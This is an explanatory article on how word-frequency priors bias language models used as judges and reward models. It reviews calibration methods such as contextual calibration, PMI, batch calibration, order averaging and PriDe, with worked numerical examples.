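# Frequency-driven priors in language models used as judges and reward models

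## What is a judge model, and where can a prior enter its verdict?

A judge model is a language model that evaluates text, most often the answers of other language models. It may score an answer out of ten or pick the better of two. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that such judges had high agreement with people but also several biases. A related type of model, the reward model, gives each answer a single number, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs.

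Judges and reward models both start from a base model, which is a language model as it stands after pretraining on a very large body of text. Pretraining teaches the model a good deal about what words mean and what tends to be true, and also how common each word, name and phrase is. The model still has this knowledge of frequency when it gives a verdict, so it can lean towards an answer before taking into account the content it is judging. This leaning is called a prior, and it is frequency-driven if it arises because a word, name, option letter or phrasing was common in training.

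### Tokens, log-odds and perplexity

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token has a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the", 0.15 of being "your" and 0.08 of being "that". To generate text, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

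A verdict can come from the same calculation. To classify a sentence as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin put it into a prompt that ends just before the answer, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" and choose the more probable word. A judge choosing between answers A and B compares the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" in the same way.

Such a comparison can be expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "all" against "the", the ratio is 0.44/0.33, or 1.33, and the log-odds are about 0.29. Zero means the two tokens are equally likely, and a negative number means the second is more likely. If only two answers are possible, log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a probability of 57%, 1 to 73% and 3 to 95%. The scale is useful because the effects of separate influences on a choice can often be added together.

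Perplexity applies next-token probabilities to a whole text. It measures how hard the text is for a given model to predict:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that occurred. Suppose a text has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If both tokens had a probability of 0.8, the perplexity would be 1.25. The exponent corrects for length, since any long text has a tiny overall probability. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently.

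Most uses of perplexity compare models on a fixed text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this comparison as a common yardstick of progress for AI developers. Research on judges instead keeps the model fixed and compares texts, so low perplexity means that the text is familiar to that particular model.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template, which asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge writes its reasoning, then an integer on the last line. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a pointwise judge without a reference answer has little to anchor its score, and the surrounding context can easily change it.

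A pairwise judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better answer. The best-known template comes from the MT-Bench evaluation of chat models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces it. The template tells the judge to compare the answers in a short explanation, then output A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and not to favour "certain names of the assistants", evidently to guard against bias from all three. According to *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), pairwise verdicts correlate better with human preferences than direct scores do. But they don't measure absolute quality, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) argues is necessary for rubric-based grading and educational feedback. Judges can also rank a longer list, answer a multiple-choice question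 or write a critique, as *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes, but most of the research on bias concerns scores and pairs.

A reward model writes nothing. Its developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer (a "linear head") that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number, the reward r. They train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked a winner, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that one is preferred:

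P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability. The difference between two rewards is thus itself a log-odds, and the arithmetic for a pairwise judge carries over to reward models unchanged. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. For each training pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

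loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's. The formula doesn't include the reason an answer was chosen, so if chosen answers tend to use more common words, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding common words.

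Verdicts of these kinds now feed into most stages of building a model. Benchmarks aggregate thousands of pairwise verdicts into a win rate for each model. Developers use judges instead of expensive human annotators to label preference data. Reward models supply the signal in reinforcement learning, and they also score sets of generated answers so that the best can be kept. Evaluators filter pretraining text too. Jurafsky and Martin describe classifiers that score the quality of each web document and often favour material resembling Wikipedia or books. Judges also review finished work, such as the student solutions to mathematics problems that *RealMath-Eval* uses as its test.

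### Where frequency can get in

**The verdict token.** A pairwise judge ends by outputting A or B, and a pointwise judge ends with a score such as 7 or 8. These are ordinary tokens that also appeared in the training text, and a model may find one more likely than another whatever precedes it. In pairwise judging, a bias towards A helps whichever answer has that label. A bias towards 8 in pointwise judging affects every answer alike, so it doesn't directly favour any of them, but it narrows the spread of scores and can lift a weak answer over a pass mark. Asking for reasoning first probably reduces these effects, because a judge that has just written that answer B contains an error has strong grounds for its choice of letter, but this does not help if the reasoning was itself biased. A reward model has no verdict token, so a prior cannot enter its judgement this way.

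**Names and labels in the prompt.** A prompt may state which model or person wrote an answer, or the items compared may themselves be names, such as those of companies or cities. Ye and colleagues list twelve biases of judges, including a change in behaviour when a prompt shows well-known model names instead of anonymous aliases. Frequency is an obvious possible cause, since famous names occur more often in text, but reputation is another. "GPT-4" appears in training data often and in sentences that praise it, so a judge that favours the name could be responding to either fact.

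A prior can enter the verdict through the wording of the judged text. Two answers can make the same point, one in stock phrases and the other in unusual ones. The evaluator processes every token of both, and it may favor a text with low perplexity because the wording is familiar. This can happen with all three kinds of evaluator, including reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of base model, Llama and Gemma. The two groups ranked words for human values differently even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the paper traced the difference to the probabilities in the base models. This shows that pretraining can affect rewards, but not that word frequency is responsible, since the words concerned things like freedom and love.

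### When a prior decides the verdict

Suppose the content of two answers favours A by 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and the judge has a prior of 0.5 towards the letter B, enough to make it choose B 62% of the time when the answers are identical. Adding the two influences gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The probability of choosing A falls from 57% to 45%, so the judge is now more likely to choose the worse answer.

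If A is much better, with evidence of 3, the same prior lowers the total to 2.5 and the probability of A from 95% to 92%, so the verdict stands. A prior of 0.5 towards B flips only the verdicts where the evidence for A is between 0 and 0.5, so the damage depends mostly on how many comparisons fall in that range. A benchmark that compares a strong model with a weak one will contain few of them. There will be many when developers compare two versions of the same model, or two samples from it, as they do when they choose between training runs or label data for the next one.

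Evidence on position bias, a preference for a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt, is consistent with this. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes experiments in which position bias varied with the gap in quality between the two responses. The MT-Bench researchers measured the bias on pairs of deliberately similar answers, made by sampling GPT-3.5 twice on the same question. This is a sensible way to expose the bias, but a poor guide to how often it would change a verdict between answers of clearly different quality.

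A prior that leaves the winner unchanged is not always harmless. It still changes the probability or the reward, and some uses depend on the size of that number as well as on which answer wins.

Judging a pair of responses in both orders can separate the evidence from the prior. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's log-odds as a preference between the two responses plus a bias towards a position. When the responses swap places, the preference stays with the responses while the bias changes sign. In the example, the log-odds in favour of the better answer are −0.2 in the original order and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 after the swap. Their average, 0.3, is the evidence, and half their difference, 0.5, is the size of the bias. A single order gives only the sum, from which the two parts can't be recovered. The method assumes that the bias is one fixed number per judge, and it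 works only for a prior attached to position. A famous name or a familiar phrasing moves with its answer when the order changes, so the calculation counts its influence as part of the preference.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two meanings in the literature on judges. In the older statistical sense, a judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. In the other sense, calibrating a judge means removing a prior from its answers. Contextual calibration does this by dividing a model's answer probabilities by those it gives when the input has no content.

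A judge can be calibrated without being free of a prior, and the reverse. If the better answer carries the letter A in 80% of pairs, a judge that ignores the answers and always outputs A with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts come entirely from its prior. A judge with no leaning towards either letter may still report 99% confidence in verdicts that are right 70% of the time. A paper that reports a "calibrated" judge may therefore have shown nothing about whether common words or letters sway it.

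### What would show that frequency is the cause

A judge's preference for the label A over B could have causes other than frequency. A is more common than B in many contexts, but it also comes first in the prompt and is the top school grade. To attribute the preference to frequency, researchers have to show that the preference rises and falls with how often the item occurs in training text, or with the probability the model assigns to it, while position, meaning and quality stay fixed.

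Position is the easiest of these to control, by swapping the order of the answers. To control for meaning and quality, Ye and colleagues change one feature of an answer, try to keep its sense and correctness intact, and check whether the verdict changes. Where such editing is impossible, researchers rely on statistical controls. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, related reward scores to word frequency and adjusted for how positive each word is, because positive words might be more common in English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether judges prefer answers in English because English text has lower perplexity. They compared the judge's log-probability for each option with the difference in perplexity, and found that language still made a difference after they accounted for perplexity.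 Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, therefore did not fully explain the preference.

In such tests, a word's count in the training text and its probability in context measure different things. "Enormous" is a fairly rare word, but it is very likely after "The room wasn't just big it was", another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples. Its probability there reflects the sense of the sentence far more than how often the word occurred in training. A judge whose scores follow probability in context may therefore be responding to fit, which is sometimes a real merit. Counts are cleaner evidence of a frequency effect, but few developers publish their training text, so researchers usually have to use word counts from some other collection of English.

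## How do calibration methods correct for common words?

The standard corrections for frequency-driven priors date from 2021, two years before LLM judges became common. Researchers were then using OpenAI's GPT-3 as a classifier, with prompts that contained a few worked examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). Accuracy depended heavily on details that should not matter. In one test on film reviews, reordering the examples alone raised a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93%.

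### Three biases in few-shot prompts

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced the instability to three biases. Majority label bias makes a model more likely to give answers that occur often in the prompt. When GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples, half of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only a quarter should have. Recency bias makes a model more likely to give answers that appear near the end of the prompt. In one case, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative after three positive example reviews followed by a negative one.

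Majority label bias and recency bias come from the prompt, but common token bias comes from pretraining. GPT-3 was more likely to give answers that were common in its training text. When the true answer to a factual question was a rare name, it often gave a common one such as "America". The main evidence comes from DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes of equal size. GPT-3 predicted the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the rate at which it predicted a label correlated with the label's frequency (r = 0.67). The prompt contained no examples, so majority label bias and recency bias could not have contributed.

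This is good evidence that frequency matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for 45% of the variation between labels, and with only 14 labels the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The frequencies came from Google Ngrams, a collection of word counts, rather than GPT-3's training text. The comparison also didn't control for meaning, and "book" may simply fit more kinds of encyclopedia entry than "artist" does.

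### Contextual calibration

The remedy in *Calibrate Before Use* is contextual calibration, which has four steps:

1. Write the prompt as usual, with any examples, but put a content-free text such as "N/A" where the test input would go.
2. Record the probability the model gives each label. This is the estimate of the prior.
3. Run the real input through the same prompt and record the label probabilities again.
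4. Divide each label's probability from step 3 by its probability from step 2, and choose the label with the largest result.

Suppose a model assigns a review probabilities of 0.70 for "Positive" and 0.30 for "Negative", but assigns 0.80 and 0.20 when the input is just "N/A". Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Rescaled to sum to one, these are about 0.37 and 0.63. The verdict changes to "Negative" because the review made "Positive" less likely than the blank input did. In log-odds, the method subtracts the prior of 1.39 from the raw value of 0.85, which leaves −0.54. With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 80%.

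Calibration made the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, much more accurate at classifying topics and question types, but it did not help on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after calibration.

| Task | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 43.9 → 73.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| DBPedia (14 classes) | 22.0 → 59.7 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
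| TREC (6 question types) | 47.4 → 57.4 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.6 → 75.8 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| RTE (entailment) | 57.8 → 57.8 | 66.2 → 65.5 |

The content-free prompt contains the same examples as the real one, so calibration removes all three biases together, and an overall gain in accuracy is weak evidence that it corrects for common words. Results without examples are better evidence, because only the pretraining prior and the wording of the prompt can bias those predictions. In that setting, calibration nearly tripled accuracy on DBPedia, where the correlation with frequency appeared.

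### Synonyms and PMI

Unlike a classifier's fixed labels, the candidate answers in multiple-choice questions change every time and may be whole phrases, which creates another problem. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question asking what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and "bathtub" takes much of the probability that belongs to the idea of a bath. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then win. The paper calls this surface form competition, where a surface form is one way of wording an idea. This competition penalises rare wordings and ideas with many synonyms.

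The proposed remedy scores an answer by how much the question raises its probability. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the question x and the answer y:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)]

P(y | x) is the answer's probability after the question, and P(y) is its probability without it. P(y | x)/P(y) equals P(x | y)/P(x) by the definition of conditional probability. Since P(x) is the same for every option, ranking by PMI gives the same order as ranking by P(x | y), which measures how well each answer predicts the question. The question is one fixed string, so its probability isn't split among synonyms.

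P(y) is hard to estimate in practice, because models learn to continue text and seldom meet a bare answer with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues therefore used the answer's probability after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because" when the question asks for a cause. They call the result domain-conditional PMI:

score(y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | domain phrase)]

In an example with invented figures, a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.01 and "whirlpool bath" 0.002 after the bathing question, so "cup" ranks first on raw probability. After the domain phrase "the answer is:" alone, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.00001. The question therefore makes "cup" 5 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely. Their scores are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 1.6 and 5.3, so "whirlpool bath" ranks first after calibration.

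The division also corrects for synonyms, as long as the question doesn't change which wording is natural. Suppose "whirlpool bath" accounts for 1% of the probability of the idea of a bath, both with the question and without it. The 1% then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving only how much the question raised the probability of the idea. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out that PMI also lowers the score of an answer that suits many questions, even when it is right, because such an answer is already likely after the domain phrase.

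Holtzman and colleagues tested PMI on 16 question sets, with no examples in the prompts. PMI gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 87% of the sets with the smallest GPT-3 and 62.5% with the largest. It raised the largest model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. PMI usually did better than contextual calibration where both had results, though not on film reviews with the largest model.

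The evidence that competition between synonyms caused the original errors is weaker. To remove the competition, the researchers rewrote a set of cause-and-effect questions so that each option came first and the model scored the same continuation after it. Before the rewriting, "it was 3 AM" was about 55 times as likely as "it was 3:30 AM" as the reason a bar closed. Afterwards, the two answers scored almost the same. If competition had been the main problem, raw probability should have been more accurate on the rewritten questions, but it was for only four of the eight models. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The paper suggests that less natural phrasing may explain some of this. Still, PMI's gains could come as much from removing a preference for common strings as from resolving competition among synonyms.

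### Better estimates of the prior

Contextual calibration assumes that "N/A" has no content. Zhao and colleagues tried nine blank inputs, and all of them improved accuracy on film reviews, but the gain ranged from 3 points for "the" to 13 for "the man." *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed that "N/A" can introduce a bias of its own. Calibrating GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on "N/A" increased its bias towards the positive label on reviews, and longer strings of "N/A" made this worse.

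The subject matter of the task caused a larger problem. In a test of hate speech detection on tweets, GPT-J had no preference between the labels "neutral" and "hate" when the input was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the input was random words from the tweets. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. It comes from the association between the tweets' vocabulary and the word "hate", not from how common that word is. Using "N/A" as the input cannot reveal this bias because "N/A" contains none of that vocabulary.

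Their method, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with strings of random words from the task's own texts, each as long as an average input. It averages the label probabilities over 20 such strings and divides by the averages as before:

prior(y) = [P(y | string₁) + … + P(y | string₂₀)] / 20

On three tweet datasets, with no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered GPT-3's average macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) from 51.5 to 36.2, while domain-context calibration raised it to 61.4. Across 24 datasets, domain-context calibration improved GPT-J's macro-F1 by 20% on average, with the largest gains where domain-label bias was greatest.

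Both "N/A" and random words can fail as calibration inputs when a task has two input texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examines a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Putting "N/A" in both places gives the model two identical texts, which it tends to treat as a match. The estimated prior then includes a judgement about content, and dividing by it distorts the results. Random words also failed on this task, perhaps because the model found accidental relations among them.

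Batch calibration does without invented inputs. It takes a batch of real, unlabelled inputs, averages the model's score for each label, and subtracts the average:

calibrated score(y | x) = log P(y | x) − batch average of log P(y | xᵢ)

Suppose four reviews have log-odds for "Positive" of 2.5, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, so the raw verdict is "Positive" every time. Subtracting their average, 1.3, leaves 1.2, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.0, which changes the last two verdicts to "Negative". Subtracting the average needs no extra model calls. In tests on PaLM 2, a family of Google models, with one worked example in the prompt, this method had the highest average accuracy of those compared across 13 classification tasks.

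If all four reviews really were positive, though, batch calibration would have turned two correct verdicts into errors, because it cannot distinguish a model's bias towards "Positive" from a batch of mostly positive reviews.

### Long labels and changing prompts

Most of these tests used single-token labels. When labels vary in length, raw scoring favours short ones, since each extra token lowers a label's probability. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 chose short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this overcorrects for familiar phrases. Once the model has produced "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, and its high probability raises the label's average.

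Contextual calibration makes matters much worse if it uses the raw products of token probabilities. If any real text makes each token of a topic label three times as likely as "N/A" does, dividing by the "N/A" probability gives a one-token label a score of 3 and a five-token label a score of 3⁵, or 243, so the longer label wins whatever the text is about. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories with names like "card delivery estimate", this version cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's macro-F1 from 37.8 to 0.1.

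Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take the geometric mean for both the real input and the content-free one before dividing. In the example, both labels now gain a factor of 3. Their normalised contextual calibration scored 59.5 on Banking77, and averaged 63.5 over eight datasets against 54.2 for raw probabilities. It did worse than raw probabilities on AG News and on a five-level sentiment task. In their explanation, the examples in those prompts already covered the full set of labels, so the model needed no correction.

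PMI also divides by small probabilities, and its success in 2021 may depend on its choice of denominator. Domain-conditional PMI had raised GPT-3's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but in the 2025 test on the same benchmark, dividing by content-free probabilities without length normalisation lowered Llama's score from 55.7 to 34.7. The cause is uncertain because the models and prompts differed. Among other differences, PMI used a phrase that leads naturally into an answer, whereas the later test averaged over content-free inputs such as "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". A model's probability estimates for very unlikely strings are unreliable, and a poor denominator can raise an answer's score just because the answer is rare.

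Another assumption is that the prior stays fixed. Many systems now choose different examples for every input, usually the ones most similar to it, and each new set of examples shifts the prior. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) predicts the shift from how surprising the model finds each example's label, measured as −log P(label) just before the label appears. If the model expects "no" and the label is "yes", the prior moves towards "yes", and a more surprising label moves it further. A small neural network takes the sequence of surprises and outputs a correction for each label.

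This raised the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models over eight datasets, from 74.1% to 78.7% for one and from 77.4% to 81.0% for the other. However, the small network needs labelled training data, unlike the older contextual and batch calibration methods. In the same experiments, contextual calibration, with the prior estimated anew for every input, lowered accuracy in 10 of 16 comparisons. Batch calibration lowered it in only two, both on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. This may be because about two thirds of the pairs in MRPC really are paraphrases, though the loss was under one point.

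### When the prior is useful

Correcting for the prior can lower accuracy even when the prior is estimated perfectly, because an answer's prior probability is sometimes evidence of whether it is correct. Holtzman and colleagues found this on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions whose correct answers are often stock phrases. PMI lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy there from 73.5% to 63.3%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, many wrong endings are odd in themselves, so a low prior probability is a clue that they are wrong. PMI removes this clue and scored 53.5%, compared with 57.6% for raw probability and 77.2% for probability averaged over the answer's tokens.

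Wiegreffe and colleagues tested PMI with six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. PMI always helped when the prompt showed only the question. When the prompt also listed the options, which the strongest models needed to do well, PMI generally lowered those models' accuracy, often substantially. Listing the options and asking for a letter put nearly all the probability on the allowed answers. Accuracy probably fell because this left little competition for PMI to correct.

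The paper also gives a simple test for whether competition between synonyms could have changed a result. It could not have if the probability left over after the top two options is smaller than the gap between them. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and all other strings together have 0.10. Even if all the remaining 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. With instruction-tuned models and two examples, no more than 5% of questions failed this test. The paper advises against PMI for such models.

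*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) includes a test of the older methods on a practical task. The researchers asked two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly, as half of them did. They counted a set-up as lopsided if the model reported anomalies in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. Of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, 11 were lopsided without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

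The result for batch calibration is surprising, since a half-and-half batch is the ideal case for it. This may be because subtracting the average centres the scores without splitting them evenly. If most log-odds are near 3 and a few are near −10, the average is well below 3, so most verdicts stay on the same side. Retrieving three similar past incidents with their correct labels worked better. None of the eight set-ups with retrieval was lopsided before correction, and contextual calibration made two of them lopsided. Retrieval also adds information about the task, so we can't infer from its success how much of the original imbalance came from common words. Balanced verdicts can also be inaccurate, since a model can report anomalies half the time but in the wrong cases.

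### From classification to judging

A pairwise judge that outputs A or B resembles a classifier with two single-token labels, so surface form competition and label length hardly matter. The judge can still have a prior over the letters, which contextual or batch calibration can in principle remove. Batch calibration is safer if the judge sees every pair in both orders, because the better answer then has the letter A exactly half the time and any overall lean towards A must be bias. When a judge accepts or rejects single answers, the correct labels may not split evenly. If 90% of a strong model's answers deserve acceptance, batch calibration will push the acceptance rate down towards half.

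Content-free inputs also cause problems for judges that decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. If both answers are "N/A", the right verdict is "yes", so calibrating on that input would probably make the judge too strict. Domain-label bias may affect judges whose labels are meaningful words, such as "toxic" and "safe". Letter labels should largely prevent this, since Fei and colleagues found no such bias on tweets labeled X and Y.

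*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) provides direct evidence that majority label bias affects judges. The study used a Llama judge to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference, keeping the answers fixed and varying the four examples in the judge's prompt. On one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the 200 answers. The judge accepted about 55% with balanced examples and 58% with three rejections and one acceptance. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86%, including 66 answers that people had rejected. A second dataset showed the same one-sided pattern.

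Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so examples of rejection must first cancel that lean. Only one set of examples favoured acceptance, and it also contained a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A test with single examples showed an effect in the same direction, but the differences were only 5 to 7 points. The bias comes from the prompt, not from how common "yes" is in training text. Ahmad and colleagues identify calibration methods as the fix for this kind of bias, but the simplest remedy they recommend is to balance the examples and average over several sets.

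These methods also need the probabilities of the verdict tokens, which some commercial services reveal only in part. If a judge reasons before answering, that reasoning has no obvious content-free version to calibrate against.

These methods don't correct a preference for familiar wording in the answers being judged. They could be extended by dividing by an answer's own prior probability, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that with full sentences this would probably penalise fluency, which is often a real merit. The methods also don't apply to reward models, which have no verdict token.

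The newer *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a pairwise judge's confidence after the fact so that it matches accuracy within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those that include an answer from the judge's own model family. This is calibration in the statistical sense, and it requires some comparisons with known correct verdicts. On pairwise benchmarks, the method made the judge more accurate and reduced miscalibration, both for groups the researchers had specified and for others. It could in principle cover answers with common wording or famous names, but its guarantee applies only to groups whose errors can be detected from the features it is given.

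## Do judges favour particular letters, positions or scores?

Pairwise prompts usually label the first answer A and the second answer B. If a judge chooses A too often, it may have a prior for the letter A, or it may prefer whichever answer comes first. Its verdicts look the same in both cases. Early reports that GPT-4 favoured "Assistant 1" had this problem, because Assistant 1 was also the first answer in the prompt. The difference matters here because only the letter is a token with a frequency in training text.

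### Separating letters from positions

The best-known attempt to separate a preference for letters from a preference for positions is now old and used exam questions instead of judging. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Moving the correct answers had large effects on accuracy. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, Llama-30B got 53.1% of the questions right with the options in their original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

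The researchers measured bias by comparing the model's recall for each letter. The recall for A is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model gets right. They used recall because counting how often the model picks each letter would mislead if the correct answers were unevenly distributed. They calculated bias as the standard deviation of the recalls for all the letters. Equal recalls give zero, while recalls of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% give 11.2 percentage points.

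Two changes to the prompt then separated letter from position:

- **Shuffling the letters.** The options might carry the labels B, D, A and C, in that order, with a new order for each question. Each letter now appears in every position, so a preference for a position no longer helps any one letter. Any remaining imbalance between letters comes from the letters themselves.
- **Removing the letters.** The model has to choose an option by its content. Any remaining imbalance comes from position.

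For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the spread was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Across all 20 models, removing the letters lowered the spread by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU and 5 to 6 points on the other two benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for particular letters was a main cause of the bias, and that position effects were smaller and less regular.

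Removing the letters did not always reduce the spread much. On MMLU, the spread rose from 7.5 to 9.6 points for Llama-2-13B and from 4.1 to 4.9 for Llama-2-70B, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out. Llama-30B's spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, which suggests that most of its bias came from position.

Removing the letters also changes how the model answers. For the open models, the researchers had to compare the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length, and average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA. The new way of answering could therefore explain some of the fall in bias, but the shuffling result for GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

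### Order averaging

Judging each pair in both orders, as described earlier, is called order averaging. It removes a pairwise judge's letter and position preferences together, provided A is always the label of the answer that comes first, so the judge can be corrected without knowing which preference causes the bias.

Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.70 when A is answer X, and 0.55 when A is answer Y. The log-odds for A are 0.847 and 0.201. Let c be the effect of content in favour of X, and b a constant preference for A:

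c + b = 0.847

−c + b = 0.201

Half the sum gives b = 0.52, and half the difference gives c = 0.32. Converting c back to a probability gives 0.58 in favour of X. The judge chose A both times because b is larger than c, but its probabilities still show a slight preference for X.

A simpler version averages the probabilities. X received 0.70 in one order and 0.45 in the other, so its average is 0.575, almost the same as the log-odds result. The two versions differ more when a probability is extreme. If X received 0.99 and 0.30, the average probability would be 0.65, but averaging the log-odds would give 0.87, because log-odds give much more weight to a very confident verdict.

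Many evaluations combine only the final verdicts. In the example, the judge outputs A twice, so the result is a tie and the preference for X is lost. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this loss on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B reason briefly and then output "better", "equal" or "worse". Taking the top verdict in each order and then combining them gave 56.7% accuracy, with ties counted as half right. Combining the probabilities before taking the top verdict gave 73.1%.

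Order averaging assumes that b is the same in both orders. The probabilities 0.70 and 0.55 could also arise if the content effect were only 0.10 and the preference for A were 0.75 when X was there and 0.30 when Y was there. The right answer would then be 0.52, not 0.58. This could happen if a judge favoured the first answer more strongly when that answer was long or opened confidently. Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns, so order averaging would count part of this bias as quality.

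Position bias varies with the gap in quality between two answers, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports. This variation would be a problem for a method that estimates one bias and applies it to every pair, but order averaging still removes the bias if it is the same in both orders of a given pair.

### Estimating the preference once

Order averaging doubles the cost of judging, and a question with four options needs at least four runs for every option to appear under every letter. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, avoids most of this cost by estimating the letter prior on a small sample. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option it labels:

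P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

The method has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%. Run each one several times, rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has contributed once to every letter's average, so the content adds the same amount to each, and the differences between the averages reflect only the prior.
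3. Convert these averages into probabilities that sum to one, and average them over the sampled questions.
4. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its estimated prior, and rescale.

If the two-answer example is the whole sample, the prior is 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. If the judge then gives A a probability of 0.60 on a new pair, dividing by the prior and rescaling lowers this to 0.47, and the verdict changes to B. PriDe estimates the prior from real options, so it doesn't need the blank input that contextual calibration uses.

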